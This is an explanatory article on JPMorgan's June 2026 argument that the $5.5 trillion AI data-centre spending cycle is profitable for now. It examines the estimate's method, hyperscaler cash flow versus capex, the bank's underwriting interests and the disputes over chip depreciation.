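# JPMorgan's June 2026 case that the $5.5 trillion AI spending cycle is profitable for now

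## What JPMorgan argued in June 2026

In June 2026, JPMorgan Chase's research arm raised its estimate of global spending on AI infrastructure through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. Its analysts argued that the companies behind most of this spending are highly profitable, that lenders are still willing to finance them, and that the boom will continue. Many investors were less sure and were asking whether AI had become a bubble, meaning that investment far exceeded what it would earn.

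The spending is capital expenditure (capex), or money spent on long-lived assets, here data centres, chips and power equipment. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the largest operators of cloud computing and data centres. These are usually Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, though the list varies. According to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026), those five companies raised about $255 billion between the start of 2026 and 10 June by selling new shares and bonds, more than twice their total for all of 2025. Four of the five have long produced plenty of cash, and Axios treated Oracle as the exception.

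### The documents

The $5.5 trillion figure comes from a note that JPMorgan's credit strategists, a team under Tarek Hamid, published on 16 June. Credit strategists study bonds and loans, and their main concern was who would lend the money. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported the figures the next day in *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026). The new total was $400 billion higher than the team's forecast of the previous November, which Bloomberg covered in *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025). The strategists expected about $4.1 trillion of the new total to come from debt.

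JPMorgan Global Research, the department that writes for institutional investors, published its mid-year outlook eight days after the credit note. The outlook is much broader than the note, and AI is one of several themes in it, alongside economic growth and geopolitics. Its full title is "Mid-year market outlook 2026: The tug of war continues", according to Structured Retail Products' *Resilient growth to support markets in H2* (2026). The department's senior analysts also discussed their views in a podcast, J.P. Morgan's *2026 mid-year outlook* (2026), which the bank recorded between 15 and 24 June.

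The business magazine Fortune brought the case to a wider public in two pieces by its senior writer Sheryl Estrada. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026), published on 25 June, summarised the outlook along with the $5.5 trillion figure and the debt forecasts. *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure* (Estrada, 2026), a newsletter published four days later, repeated the main figures and gave 24 June as the outlook's release date. Estrada credited the $5.5 trillion to the outlook, although Hamid's team had published it the week before.

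The phrases "What bubble?" and "profitable–for now" come from Fortune's headline, not from JPMorgan. Fortune's photo caption fairly summarizes the bank's argument as profitable hyperscalers, debt markets that are holding and a cycle that has room to run. But JPMorgan's analysts sounded more guarded in their own words. Fabio Bassi, the head of cross-asset research, said in the podcast that so many investors had crowded into AI that a flash crash or a correction was possible, though he did not expect it to end the boom.

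### Profit, cash and credit

The argument depends on financial terms that are easy to confuse. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in during a period, and free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex.

Suppose a company collects $100 billion from its customers in a year and pays $60 billion for wages, electricity and other running costs. Its operating cash flow is $40 billion. If it also spends $50 billion on data centres that year, its free cash flow is minus $10 billion, and it must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to cover the gap. But accountants spread the $50 billion over the years in which the company expects to use the equipment. Over five years that comes to $10 billion a year, so the company reports a profit of $30 billion before interest and tax. A company can therefore legitimately report a profit while it is short of cash.

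Rating agencies grade debt by how likely the borrower is to default. Bonds and loans rated BBB- or better (Baa3 on Moody's scale) count as investment grade, or high grade. Even a very safe company pays more to borrow than a government does, and the difference is the company's credit spread. If a ten-year government bond yields 4% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5%, the spread is one percentage point, or 100 basis points. Spreads widen when lenders grow nervous about a borrower, and also when borrowers issue more bonds than investors want to buy.

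### The three claims

JPMorgan's argument starts with the hyperscalers' profits because the rest depends on them. In 金融界's Chinese version, Hamid's team called the companies' profitability astonishing and expected their cash flow to exceed $900 billion by 2027. Estrada specifies that this means operating cash flow, and also cites the bank's forecasts of hyperscaler capex of $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027. If all these figures cover the same companies, the group will soon have good profits but negative free cash flow, like the company in the example.

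The strategists were not alarmed by this. They said the companies borrow because terms are good, and can turn to their own cash flow or the stock market once debt becomes less attractive. But a group that spends more than its operations bring in cannot replace debt with cash flow alone. It would also have to sell shares, draw on savings, or build less.

The evidence that debt markets were holding covered both AI borrowers and corporate debt in general. Hamid's team counted more than $300 billion of bond sales connected with AI and data centres since November. The day before their note, the chip designer Nvidia sold $25 billion of high-grade bonds, which drew orders of up to $85 billion. On corporate debt in general, Stephen Dulake, co-head of global fundamental research, said in the J.P. Morgan podcast that credit spreads had been "a lot less volatile than other asset classes" in the first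 half of the year. He attributed this mostly to yields high enough to keep institutional investors interested. He thought spreads might widen a little if the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sooner than expected.

Dulake was describing the whole public market, which includes many borrowers outside AI. AI companies' bonds could be under strain even if the market average looks healthy. The Nvidia sale is therefore better evidence for the claim, though it shows only the demand for one exceptionally strong borrower's debt on one day.

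JPMorgan used forecasts and evidence of demand to argue that the spending cycle could continue. Global Research expected growth to keep coming from what it calls the AI upstream, the companies that build and supply data centres, chips and supporting equipment. Bassi pointed to strong demand for computing power after the AI developer Anthropic released its Mythos model, and expected capex to broaden, centred on the United States but including some emerging markets. Estrada reports that the United States receives about 85% of venture capital invested in AI and machine learning, and that the bank expects China, South Korea and Taiwan to benefit because they help make semiconductors.

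The 85% is America's share of AI funding. It shows where AI start-ups raise venture capital, but it has little bearing on how long the building will last, because the hyperscalers are old, enormous companies that pay for their data centres in other ways. The Innovation Economy Update of J.P. Morgan (2026), from another part of the bank, gives a similar number for a different measure, AI's share of all venture funding, which was 89% in the first half of 2026, up from 65% in 2025.

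### Whose profit

JPMorgan applies "profitable" to the companies building data centres, not to the data centres themselves. This is the largest gap in the case as it reached the public.

If the company with $40 billion of operating cash flow earned all of it from search advertising, and its new data centres earned nothing in their first year, it would still report a profit of $30 billion. An old and lucrative business can pay for a poor investment for years before the accounts show the poor return. To judge the data centres themselves, one would have to estimate the extra revenue they will bring in over their working lives, subtract the cost of running them, and compare the result with the $50 billion.

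Estrada's article shifts from one meaning of "profitable" to the other. She writes in the first sentence that the surge in AI investment is becoming increasingly profitable, and the headline applies the word to the capex itself, but the supporting figure is the operating cash flow of whole companies. She is careful later in the article, where she asks whether demand will grow fast enough to justify the new capacity and reports that investors disagree about how long the returns will take.

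"Over time, investors will ask for the return on investment", Bassi said, but he did not expect this to become the compelling question in the second half of 2026. He did not claim that the returns had arrived. His forecast covers investors' concerns over six months, while the $5.5 trillion in spending runs to 2030, so it does not show whether the money will be recovered.

### The other voices at JPMorgan

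Several parts of JPMorgan publish market views for different clients, and in mid-2026 those views differed, though newspapers tend to attribute them simply to "JPMorgan".

J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which runs investment funds, was less optimistic than Global Research. On 15 June, the day before Hamid's note, its team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa published *The AI investment boom is reshaping stock market winners* (2026). The team said that in November it had thought it impossible to tell whether AI capex would earn a sufficient return. It considered the news since then mostly good: more companies were paying for AI, and investors were distinguishing strong firms from weak ones, which they tend not to do late in a bubble. But it still considered the return on investment uncertain and advised clients to be selective. It also estimated that capex would take up 93% of the hyperscalers'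 operating cash flow in 2026, up from 33% in 2023. In its US *Investment outlook*, J.P. Morgan Asset Management said that share prices were being kept strong by earnings from the AI build-out, "not by a strong economy".

Michael Cembalest, who chairs market and investment strategy for the asset and wealth management division, had been even warier. His outlook for the year, *Smothering Heights* (Cembalest, 2026), named four medium-term risks. One was a "metaverse moment" for the hyperscalers' profits after $1.3 trillion of capex and research spending, a reference to the large sums Meta sank into virtual worlds. The others were a shortage of electricity in the United States, competition from China, and Taiwan. He is not an outlier at the firm. In the middle of the year, the division wrote about Taiwan again in J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Semiquincententacles* (2026), in a chapter on the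 weak point of America's lead in AI.

J.P. Morgan Private Bank (2026), which advises wealthy families and oversees more than $3.5 trillion for its clients, took the most favorable tone. By August its strategists were writing in Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026) that the debate was shifting from whether AI spending was worth it to the scale of adoption. The chief executive speaks for the whole firm in an annual letter to shareholders and in interviews, but he and the analysts are not bound by each other's statements.

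JPMorgan's divisions gave different figures even for hyperscaler capex in 2026. Global Research's figure in June was $650 billion. Asset Management used $697 billion for five American companies, which it described as an estimate by sell-side analysts, who work for banks and brokers. The private bank's strategists had nearly $791 billion in August, after the companies had reported another round of results. Press coverage can make the bank seem to hold a single view. In the same year as Fortune's "What bubble?", the Miami Herald (2026) wrote of a trajectory in AI borrowing that "alarms JPMorgan".

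### The bank's own stake

JPMorgan also earns money by arranging the kind of debt that its strategists forecast, and it advertises the fact. In an article on the financing of data centres, J.P. Morgan (2026) describes three of its deals:

| Borrower or project | What JPMorgan arranged | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas | $9.6 billion in two construction loans | Sole underwriter and sole structuring agent |
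| Hut 8's Beacon Point data centre in Texas, June 2026 | $4.25 billion of secured bonds | Lead bank on the sale |
| CoreWeave, April 2026 | $5.25 billion, of which $3.5 billion in bonds that convert into shares | Lead bank on the sale |

Stargate is a programme to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres and energy. CoreWeave is a newer type of company that the bank calls "AI-first".

In the Hut 8 deal, the developer borrowed 95% of the project's construction cost, which JPMorgan calls the highest loan-to-cost ratio ever for a bond of its type. The bonds paid 165 basis points over US government debt, a record low spread for data-centre construction. When JPMorgan's strategists raised their forecast of AI debt to $4.1 trillion that same month, they cited rising loan-to-cost ratios, a trend that another part of the bank was helping to set.

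This gives the bank a reason to want its forecast of $4.1 trillion in borrowing to come true, since more borrowing would mean more fees for its investment bank. It does not follow that the analysts distorted their numbers. Much of the case can be checked without trusting them, because the hyperscalers publish their cash flow and capex every quarter and anyone can look up a bond's spread. The bank's interest matters more for forecasts that cannot be checked yet, such as spending in 2029 or the eventual return on it, and readers would do well to seek estimates of these from people who earn nothing from the deals. An underwriter also has some reason for caution, because it commits to provide the money before it has found other lenders to take the debt, and it is left holding the loan if they stay away.

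Scott Wilcoxen, JPMorgan's head of digital infrastructure investment banking, acknowledged uncertainty in the same article about "how, when and in what magnitude" demand would turn into revenue. John Servidea, the bank's co-head of investment-grade finance, thought lenders were doing their due diligence and saw no "blind euphoria".

The research department has published findings that would not have helped the bankers sell bonds. On 7 August, Erica Spear and fellow strategists reported that bonds SpaceX and Amazon had issued over the summer were trading weakly, and that spreads on some hyperscalers' debt had at one point widened by about 15 basis points, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026). In the same report, they continued to recommend Oracle's bonds, although S&P Global had recently downgraded the company. The fees do not show whether that recommendation reflected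 stubbornness or sound judgement.

A document's formal status is also a poor guide to its tone. J.P. Morgan Asset Management labels its outlook a marketing communication and "non-independent research", which it did not prepare under the legal requirements meant to keep investment research independent. The wealth managers likewise tell readers of J.P. Morgan's *Mid-Year Outlook 2026* (2026) not to regard it as research. Yet Asset Management, whose outlook has the weaker formal status, raised the harder questions about returns in June. It also has an interest in advising clients to be selective, because it charges them for selecting investments.

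## How the $5.5 trillion total is estimated

Builders measure the size of an AI data centre by the electrical power it can draw, because power limits how many chips can run at once. They use megawatts or, for the largest sites and whole countries, gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). An analyst can estimate the cost of the entire build-out by forecasting how many gigawatts companies will add and multiplying that by the cost per gigawatt.

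In November 2025, Hamid's team forecast that companies would build 122 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2026 and 2030. The team expected this to cost at least $5 trillion and possibly as much as $7 trillion, according to InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025). Estrada gives the estimate more exactly, as $5.1 trillion, which implies a cost per megawatt of:

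$5.1 trillion ÷ 122,000 megawatts ≈ $42 million

The strategists' yearly figures are consistent with this total. They expected the industry to need about $700 billion in 2026 and more than $1.4 trillion in 2030. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and at that rate spending from 2026 through 2030 adds up to $5.1 trillion.

The capacity forecast is the weaker part of the method. The strategists thought that only physical constraints would limit demand for data centres, and InvestmentNews lists computing resources, real estate and energy as examples. Their 122 gigawatts is therefore closer to a forecast of how much the industry can build than of how much computing customers will pay for. A longer wait for gas turbines, which already took three or four years to arrive, would lower the total, but a shortage of paying customers would lower it only if builders noticed in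 time and stopped.

### What a megawatt costs

An independent estimate of the unit cost is almost the same. The economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, or $41 million per megawatt. Computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, mostly for about 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips at about $4 million each. The building costs $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion. The research group Epoch AI also starts with the equipment. It infers the number of servers from the power available to them, then adds the cost of the network, the building and the substations.

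The match may be less close than it looks, because "a megawatt" can mean either a data centre's total power, including cooling, or only the power that reaches its computers. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that a site draws 1.2 megawatts for every megawatt that reaches the computers, so his 200-megawatt campus has only 167 megawatts of computing capacity, at $49 million per megawatt. JPMorgan's November report also mentioned the challenge of adding 150 gigawatts of power, which is about what 122 gigawatts of computers would draw with cooling included (122 × 1.2 = 146). The strategists may therefore have been counting computing capacity alone, in which case their $42 million per megawatt is about 15% lower than Van Nieuwerburgh's comparable figure.

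Estrada also quotes a much lower cost from JPMorgan, $15 million per megawatt, which would put 122 gigawatts at $1.8 trillion. That figure comes from an example of how generously investors were valuing expansion, in which a company's market value rises by more than the company spends.

The most likely explanation is that the $15 million excludes chips, though Estrada does not say so. Without the computing equipment, Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs $13 million per megawatt of total power, or nearly $16 million per megawatt of computing capacity. IB Interview Questions, a study site for aspiring bankers, cites similar estimates from two property companies. Cushman & Wakefield put the average for new North American sites in 2026 at $17.6 million without chips, and CBRE put the most demanding buildings at $14 million to $16 million.

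Often a developer pays for the building and leases it to a tenant, which installs its own chips. The property company JLL reports that this equipment can cost the tenant as much as $25 million per megawatt for AI. Adding the developer's $15 million gives $40 million, close to the unit cost behind JPMorgan's total. Because the costs are split, a developer that borrows 95% of the cost of a $15 million building has borrowed only about a third of the $42 million that a working megawatt costs.

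### The $400 billion added in June

The June revision raised the total by 8%. Estrada attributes the increase to higher capacity and a shift in financing. But the financing shift mainly changes who supplies the money, so it can raise the total only indirectly, if easier credit lets developers start projects they would otherwise have postponed.

Neither Estrada nor 金融界 gives a new capacity figure for June. At the November unit cost, $400 billion would pay for about 10 more gigawatts, bringing the total to roughly 132. If capacity stayed at 122 gigawatts, the cost must have risen to $45 million per megawatt.

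A change of that size is small compared with the disagreement over what a gigawatt costs. According to The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*, analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimate $36 billion, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates $60 billion to $80 billion. The roughly 110 gigawatts that companies had announced would cost about $4 trillion on Bernstein's figure and $6.6 trillion at the bottom of Huang's range. JPMorgan's 122 gigawatts would cost $4.4 trillion on Bernstein's figure and $7.3 trillion to $9.8 trillion on Huang's. Huang sells the most expensive part of a data centre, so he knows its price well, but he also benefits when customers budget more for it.

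### Whose spending the total includes

金融界 attributed the $5.5 trillion to the hyperscalers, although its headline gave the figure as the total cost of building AI infrastructure. Estrada describes it as global AI-related capex. Coinlive, which summarised Hamid's note in English, calls it total investment in AI infrastructure.

The broader reading fits JPMorgan's other numbers better. At the start of the year, JPMorgan expected the five largest American hyperscalers to spend $524 billion on capex in 2026, a forecast it later raised to $697 billion. Two months before the first forecast, Hamid's team had estimated that the whole industry would need about $700 billion in 2026, which left roughly a quarter for other companies' projects. In June, the strategists expected $350 billion of the total to come from leveraged finance, the market for borrowers rated below investment grade, which the big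 hyperscalers do not normally use.

The $5.5 trillion is best read as the cost of AI data centres worldwide, whoever owns them. Reporters understandably credited it to the hyperscalers, which rent many of the data centres that other companies build. Subtracting hyperscaler capex from the total does not show what everyone else will spend, because some of that capex has nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, and a data centre that a hyperscaler rents may appear in the developer's capex instead.

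With that caution, the total looks low compared with JPMorgan's own June forecast for hyperscaler spending, which adds up to at least $1.75 trillion for 2026 and 2027. If all of that were AI spending, at most $3.75 trillion would remain for 2028 to 2030, or $1.25 trillion a year for all builders worldwide. If the hyperscalers kept spending at their 2027 rate of $1.1 trillion a year, they would account for almost 90% of that.

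The hyperscalers seem to account for a smaller share than that. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put spending by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, or about two-thirds of the almost $1 trillion that companies and governments would spend on data centres worldwide. With a similar share, both of JPMorgan's June forecasts could hold only if the hyperscalers cut back after 2027 or spent much of their capex on something other than AI.

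### What happened to the 2026 forecast

The June forecast of $650 billion for 2026 was soon out of date. Estrada does not list the companies it covers, so it may be lower than other estimates partly because it includes fewer companies. But forecasts for the usual five companies also rose quickly over the summer, as shown by two reports five weeks apart, LPL Research's *What AI’s Next Act Might Look Like* and Gupta and Roberts's *AI’s next act doesn’t have to choose* (2026). Gupta and Roberts are strategists at JPMorgan's private bank, and the forecast they cite is the consensus of outside analysts.

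By late November, Goldman Sachs expected hyperscaler capex to grow by 50% to $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声* (2026). This implies about $800 billion for 2026.

| Date of estimate | Source | Companies | Capex in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | J.P. Morgan | Five largest US hyperscalers | $524 billion |
| June | JPMorgan Global Research, from Estrada | Hyperscalers, not listed | $650 billion |
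| Mid-2026 | J.P. Morgan | Five largest US hyperscalers | $697 billion |
| 30 June | LPL Research | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | More than $750 billion |
| 3 August | Gupta and Roberts | The same five | $791 billion |
| September | Van Nieuwerburgh | The same five | More than $800 billion |
| November | Goldman Sachs, from 东方财富网 | Hyperscalers, not listed | About $800 billion, implied |

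Spending that companies had already reported supports the later estimates. Chase calculates that capex at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft was 94% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the five companies' capex in 2025 at more than $400 billion. If capex at all five grew at that rate for the whole of 2026, they would spend at least $780 billion. Oracle's financial year ends in May, so the periods do not match exactly, but Oracle is too small a part of the group to affect this conclusion.

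JPMorgan's June forecast was therefore about $150 billion too low, even though the year was almost half over. The higher spending supports the bank's argument that the boom would continue, but it also means the companies needed more cash than the bank had allowed for.

JPMorgan's own estimate for 2026 was still lower in November. Hamid's team expected AI-related capex to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, which implies a little over $700 billion in 2026 for the whole industry, less than other analysts expected from the hyperscalers alone. The most plausible reason is that JPMorgan left out capex unrelated to AI, though it may also have counted some spending in a different year.

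### Rival estimates

In *Why we believe equities can still move higher*, from June, strategists at the Swiss bank UBS expected "overall AI-related capex" to rise by 68% to about $820 billion in 2026, and thought it might turn out higher. That is more than JPMorgan's $650 billion for the hyperscalers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because UBS's appears to cover the whole world, as its earlier forecasts did. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's figure of almost $1 trillion is closer in scope to UBS's, though it also includes governments.

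Over the longer period, UBS had forecast less spending than JPMorgan. UBS's *Why the potential of AI increasingly depends on execution in power* (2025) put global AI capex at $423 billion in 2025 and $1.3 trillion in 2030, or growth of 25% a year. That growth would bring spending from 2026 to 2030 to about $4.3 trillion, compared with JPMorgan's forecast of $5.1 trillion in the same month. The consultancy McKinsey's projection was close to JPMorgan's, at $5.2 trillion by 2030, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

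JLL estimated a much smaller total, about $3 trillion for 100 gigawatts by 2030, mostly because its forecast uses a lower cost of $30 million per megawatt. JLL includes ordinary data centres and companies' on-site computer rooms, which do not need such expensive chips. It expects tenants to spend $1 trillion to $2 trillion on equipment, or $10 million to $20 million per megawatt, below the $25 million that AI can require.

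Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is the highest, at $10.3 trillion for the United States alone between 2025 and 2032. His unit cost is close to JPMorgan's, but he covers a longer period and expects more capacity. He expects American builders to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and to have begun spending on another 118. S&P Global projects that American capacity will grow from 62 gigawatts in March 2026 to 152 gigawatts in 2030, an increase of about 90. JPMorgan's figure of 122 gigawatts for the whole world is compatible with S&P Global's projection if about three-quarters of new capacity is American. It is much harder to reconcile with Van Nieuwerburgh's, unless a very large amount of American capacity opens in 2031 and 2032.

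### The November 2026 replacement

In a new estimate published in late November 2026, Hamid and his colleague Nathaniel Rosenbaum expected the industry to add 151 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion, or about $46 million per megawatt.

June's $5.5 trillion estimate is $1.5 trillion higher than the one from five months earlier, partly because it covers a different period. The new period drops 2026, when spending was relatively low, and adds 2031, when the strategists expect it to be much higher. The November 2025 estimate is a better starting point for separating the causes of the increase, because its capacity figure is known.

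If JPMorgan had kept its old forecast and only moved the period forward by a year, it would have subtracted the $0.7 trillion for 2026 and added a figure for 2031. Assuming spending in 2031 matched the $1.4 trillion for 2030, the new total would be $5.8 trillion, enough for 139 gigawatts at the old cost per megawatt. JPMorgan actually forecast 151 gigawatts, and the extra 12 would have added $0.5 trillion at the old cost. The higher cost per megawatt, applied to all 151 gigawatts, accounts for the rest.

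| Change since November 2025 | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Period moves from 2026–2030 to 2027–2031 | +$0.7 trillion |
| More capacity than on the old path | +$0.5 trillion |
| Cost per megawatt rises from $42 million to $46 million | +$0.7 trillion |
| All three | +$1.9 trillion |

The first two rows depend on the assumption about 2031. If spending kept growing by 19% that year, the later period would account for nearly $1 trillion of the increase and extra capacity for about $0.25 trillion. The effect of cost would stay at $0.7 trillion.

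An 11% rise in the unit cost within a year is plausible, given that J.P. Morgan reports rising memory prices and shortages of chips, electrical gear and skilled labour. The mix of spending is also changing. According to 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026), the strategists expected financing to shift from buildings towards computing hardware, and chips might need four times as much financing as power equipment by 2031.

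Still, dividing spending by capacity gives only a rough unit cost, because companies pay for a data centre before it opens. According to the bank's note, as reported in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026), most of the money raised in 2027 will go to projects in 2028. In a growing industry, each period therefore includes a good deal of spending on data centres that open later, which can inflate the unit cost. In Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast, an extreme case, dividing $10.3 trillion by the 183 gigawatts finished by 2032 gives $56 million per megawatt, though he puts the real cost at $41 million. JPMorgan's figures may be too high for the same reason, though probably by less in the newer estimate, since the bank now expects spending to level off in 2028.

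The $5.5 trillion total does not depend on spending growth after 2027. JPMorgan expects capex of $1.4 trillion that year, and five years at that rate would come to $7 trillion. In November 2025, the same team did not expect spending to reach that level until 2030.

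## Whether the hyperscalers' profits cover the spending

JPMorgan's forecasts imply that the hyperscalers' profits will not cover their spending, at least in 2027. Estrada reports that the bank expects more than $900 billion of operating cash flow and more than $1.1 trillion of capex, which would leave the companies about $200 billion short before dividends and share buybacks. Both figures are minimums, so the forecast gap could be somewhat wider or narrower.

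Spending is growing much faster than operating cash flow. J.P. Morgan Asset Management expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend $697 billion on capex in 2026, or 93% of their operating cash flow, which implies cash flow of about $750 billion. If the 2027 forecasts cover the same companies, cash flow will rise by a fifth and capex by more than half. Capex would then exceed operating cash flow, which can happen even when a business is very healthy.

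Capex expectations have risen since June. In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Charles Fitzgerald, an investor who tracks the companies' spending, considers $1 trillion likely in 2027 for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone. Goldman Sachs forecasts $1.2 trillion for the hyperscalers, and 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. If operating cash flow is $900 billion, the last two figures would leave a shortfall of $300 billion to $400 billion. Payments to shareholders would add to it. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that Microsoft returned $10.2 billion to shareholders between July and September. At that pace, it would return about $40 billion a year.

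JPMorgan regards the borrowing that fills this gap as a choice, but profits alone will not pay for the plan.

### The third-quarter results

The most recent results, for July to September 2026, show that the shortfall had already begun.

| Company | Revenue growth on a year earlier | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12% | About $45 billion (estimate) | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion |
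| Alphabet | 25% | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | 19% | About $64 billion (estimate) | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | 26% | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| All four | 18% | About $184 billion | $210 billion | −$26 billion |

The free cash flow figures come from 王, and Fitzgerald gives matching capex figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Both estimates of operating cash flow add capex to free cash flow. They are probably a little high, because Amazon's and Microsoft's capex includes equipment on finance leases, which accountants treat as purchases even though the company pays over time.

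The table omits Oracle, whose quarters end a month earlier than the others'. Oracle entered the boom with the least room to borrow. Cembalest (2026) recalls in *Rear Window* that its debt was already five times its equity in September 2025, compared with half of equity at Amazon and less than that at the other three.

The four companies still had a surplus over a full year, but it was shrinking quickly. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow at $62 billion for the year to September, down from $151 billion for the year to June and $209 billion a year earlier, so the third quarter of 2026 was $88 billion worse than the third quarter of 2025. If the fourth quarter falls short of the fourth quarter of 2025 by as much, the annual surplus will be gone by the end of December.

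Amazon is the clearest case because its business is doing so well. Its operating cash flow rose from $139.5 billion in 2025 to $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, and in the third quarter Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever. But between the same two periods, its free cash flow fell from $11.2 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

Some of the quarter's weakness was temporary. Alphabet paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and built up stocks of the AI chips it has begun selling to outside customers. Its capex came to 121% of operating cash flow, and its free cash flow would still have been about minus $4 billion without the fine, as Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Microsoft's surplus may also have been temporary. The company spent $45 billion instead of the planned $50 billion or so because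 suppliers delivered some data-centre capacity late. If Microsoft was going to lease that capacity, though, the delay did little to raise free cash flow.

The bank's forecast of operating cash flow looks attainable. The four companies were bringing in about $184 billion a quarter, or $736 billion a year, and would need to increase that by 22% to reach $900 billion without Oracle. Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 29% in the past year. S&P Global nevertheless expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to be negative in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 王. S&P's group includes the usual five companies plus SpaceX, which also develops AI models.

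The companies are not about to run out of money. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, notes that Meta held more than $82 billion in cash and marketable securities, nearly forty times its shortfall for the quarter. Spending that companies have promised but not yet made is a larger concern. On its October earnings call, Alphabet disclosed $924 billion of future purchase commitments, for items including equipment, leases and energy, and a further $152 billion of obligations that include leases yet to begin. The purchase commitments equal about five and a half years of its operating cash flow at the third quarter's rate. Alphabet may well be able to afford them, since they run over several years and its cash flow is growing. But it has less freedom to stop spending than annual capex forecasts suggest.

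### How profits can rise while the cash runs out

The four companies' combined operating profit rose by 19%, from $107 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $128 billion, while their free cash flow turned negative. Without $9.9 billion of legal charges at Meta, operating profit would have risen by 28%.

Both sets of figures can be right, because a company pays for a chip upfront but deducts the cost from its profit over the chip's useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it. The yearly deduction is called depreciation.

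Suppose the companies spend $600 billion on chips and write the cost off evenly over a useful life of six years. The charge is $100 billion a year, so in the year of the purchase, free cash flow falls by $600 billion but profit by only $100 billion. If the useful life is four years, the charge is $150 billion a year. The total charge is the same, but profit is $50 billion lower than under the six-year schedule in each of the first four years and $100 billion higher in each of the next two, when nothing remains to write off.

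Now suppose they spend the same amount every year:

| Year | Cash spent on chips | Depreciation, six-year life | Depreciation, four-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion |
| 2 | $600 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion |
| 3 | $600 billion | $300 billion | $450 billion |
| 4 | $600 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion |
| 5 | $600 billion | $500 billion | $600 billion |
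| 6 | $600 billion | $600 billion | $600 billion |

Depreciation eventually equals annual spending, and from then on the assumed life no longer affects profit. Until then, reported profit is well above what it would be if the business expensed its spending immediately. The hyperscalers are at the early end of the table, and their rising spending keeps moving them back towards the first row. The full depreciation charge will reach their profits when capex stops growing, which is also when investors are likely to be most nervous about the returns.

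Alphabet's figures show the size of the delay. It told analysts in October that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of about six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to forty years. With that split and those lives, the $51.4 billion it spent in the quarter will reduce its profit by about $6 billion to $8 billion a year at first, or 12% to 16% of the cash spent.

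A dispute about useful lives cannot change JPMorgan's $900 billion, because operating cash flow leaves out the cost of the chips altogether.

### Burry's charge, and how long chips earn

Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the hyperscalers in November 2025 of inflating their profits by understating depreciation. He argued in a post on X that companies should not be spreading the cost of computing equipment over more years when Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By 2028, he thought, this would inflate Oracle's earnings by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

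The lives did get longer. Cembalest collected the assumptions from company filings for his January outlook and estimated what would happen to earnings if the companies used three years for AI chips and networking equipment bought since the start of 2023:

| Company | Assumed life in 2020 | Assumed life in 2025 | Change in earnings per share with a three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 years | 5 years | −7% |
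| Meta | 3 years | 5.5 years | −7% |
| Microsoft | 3 years | 6 years | −7% |
| Alphabet | 3 years | 6 years | −6% |
| Oracle | 5 years | 6 years | −17% |

The timing weakens the accusation of manipulation. Microsoft began assuming a six-year server life in 2022 and Alphabet in 2023, before AI chips made up most of what they bought. Ordinary servers were improving slowly then, so keeping them longer was reasonable. It is less clear whether a life chosen for those servers suits AI chips, and the companies disagree. In 2025, Amazon cut its assumption from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta raised its assumption from five to five and a half. Alphabet was still using six in October 2026.

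Nvidia rejected the criticism in a memo to analysts. It said that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still running at high utilisation and earning good margins, well past the two or three years that critics allowed. Cembalest gives other reasons why chips may stay in use for longer. An owner can move an old chip from training models to running them, or resell it in an emerging market, and replacing it may mean rebuilding the power and cooling around it. But he also cites evidence that about 9% of data-centre chips fail each year, which would leave only 57% working after six years if owners never repaired them.

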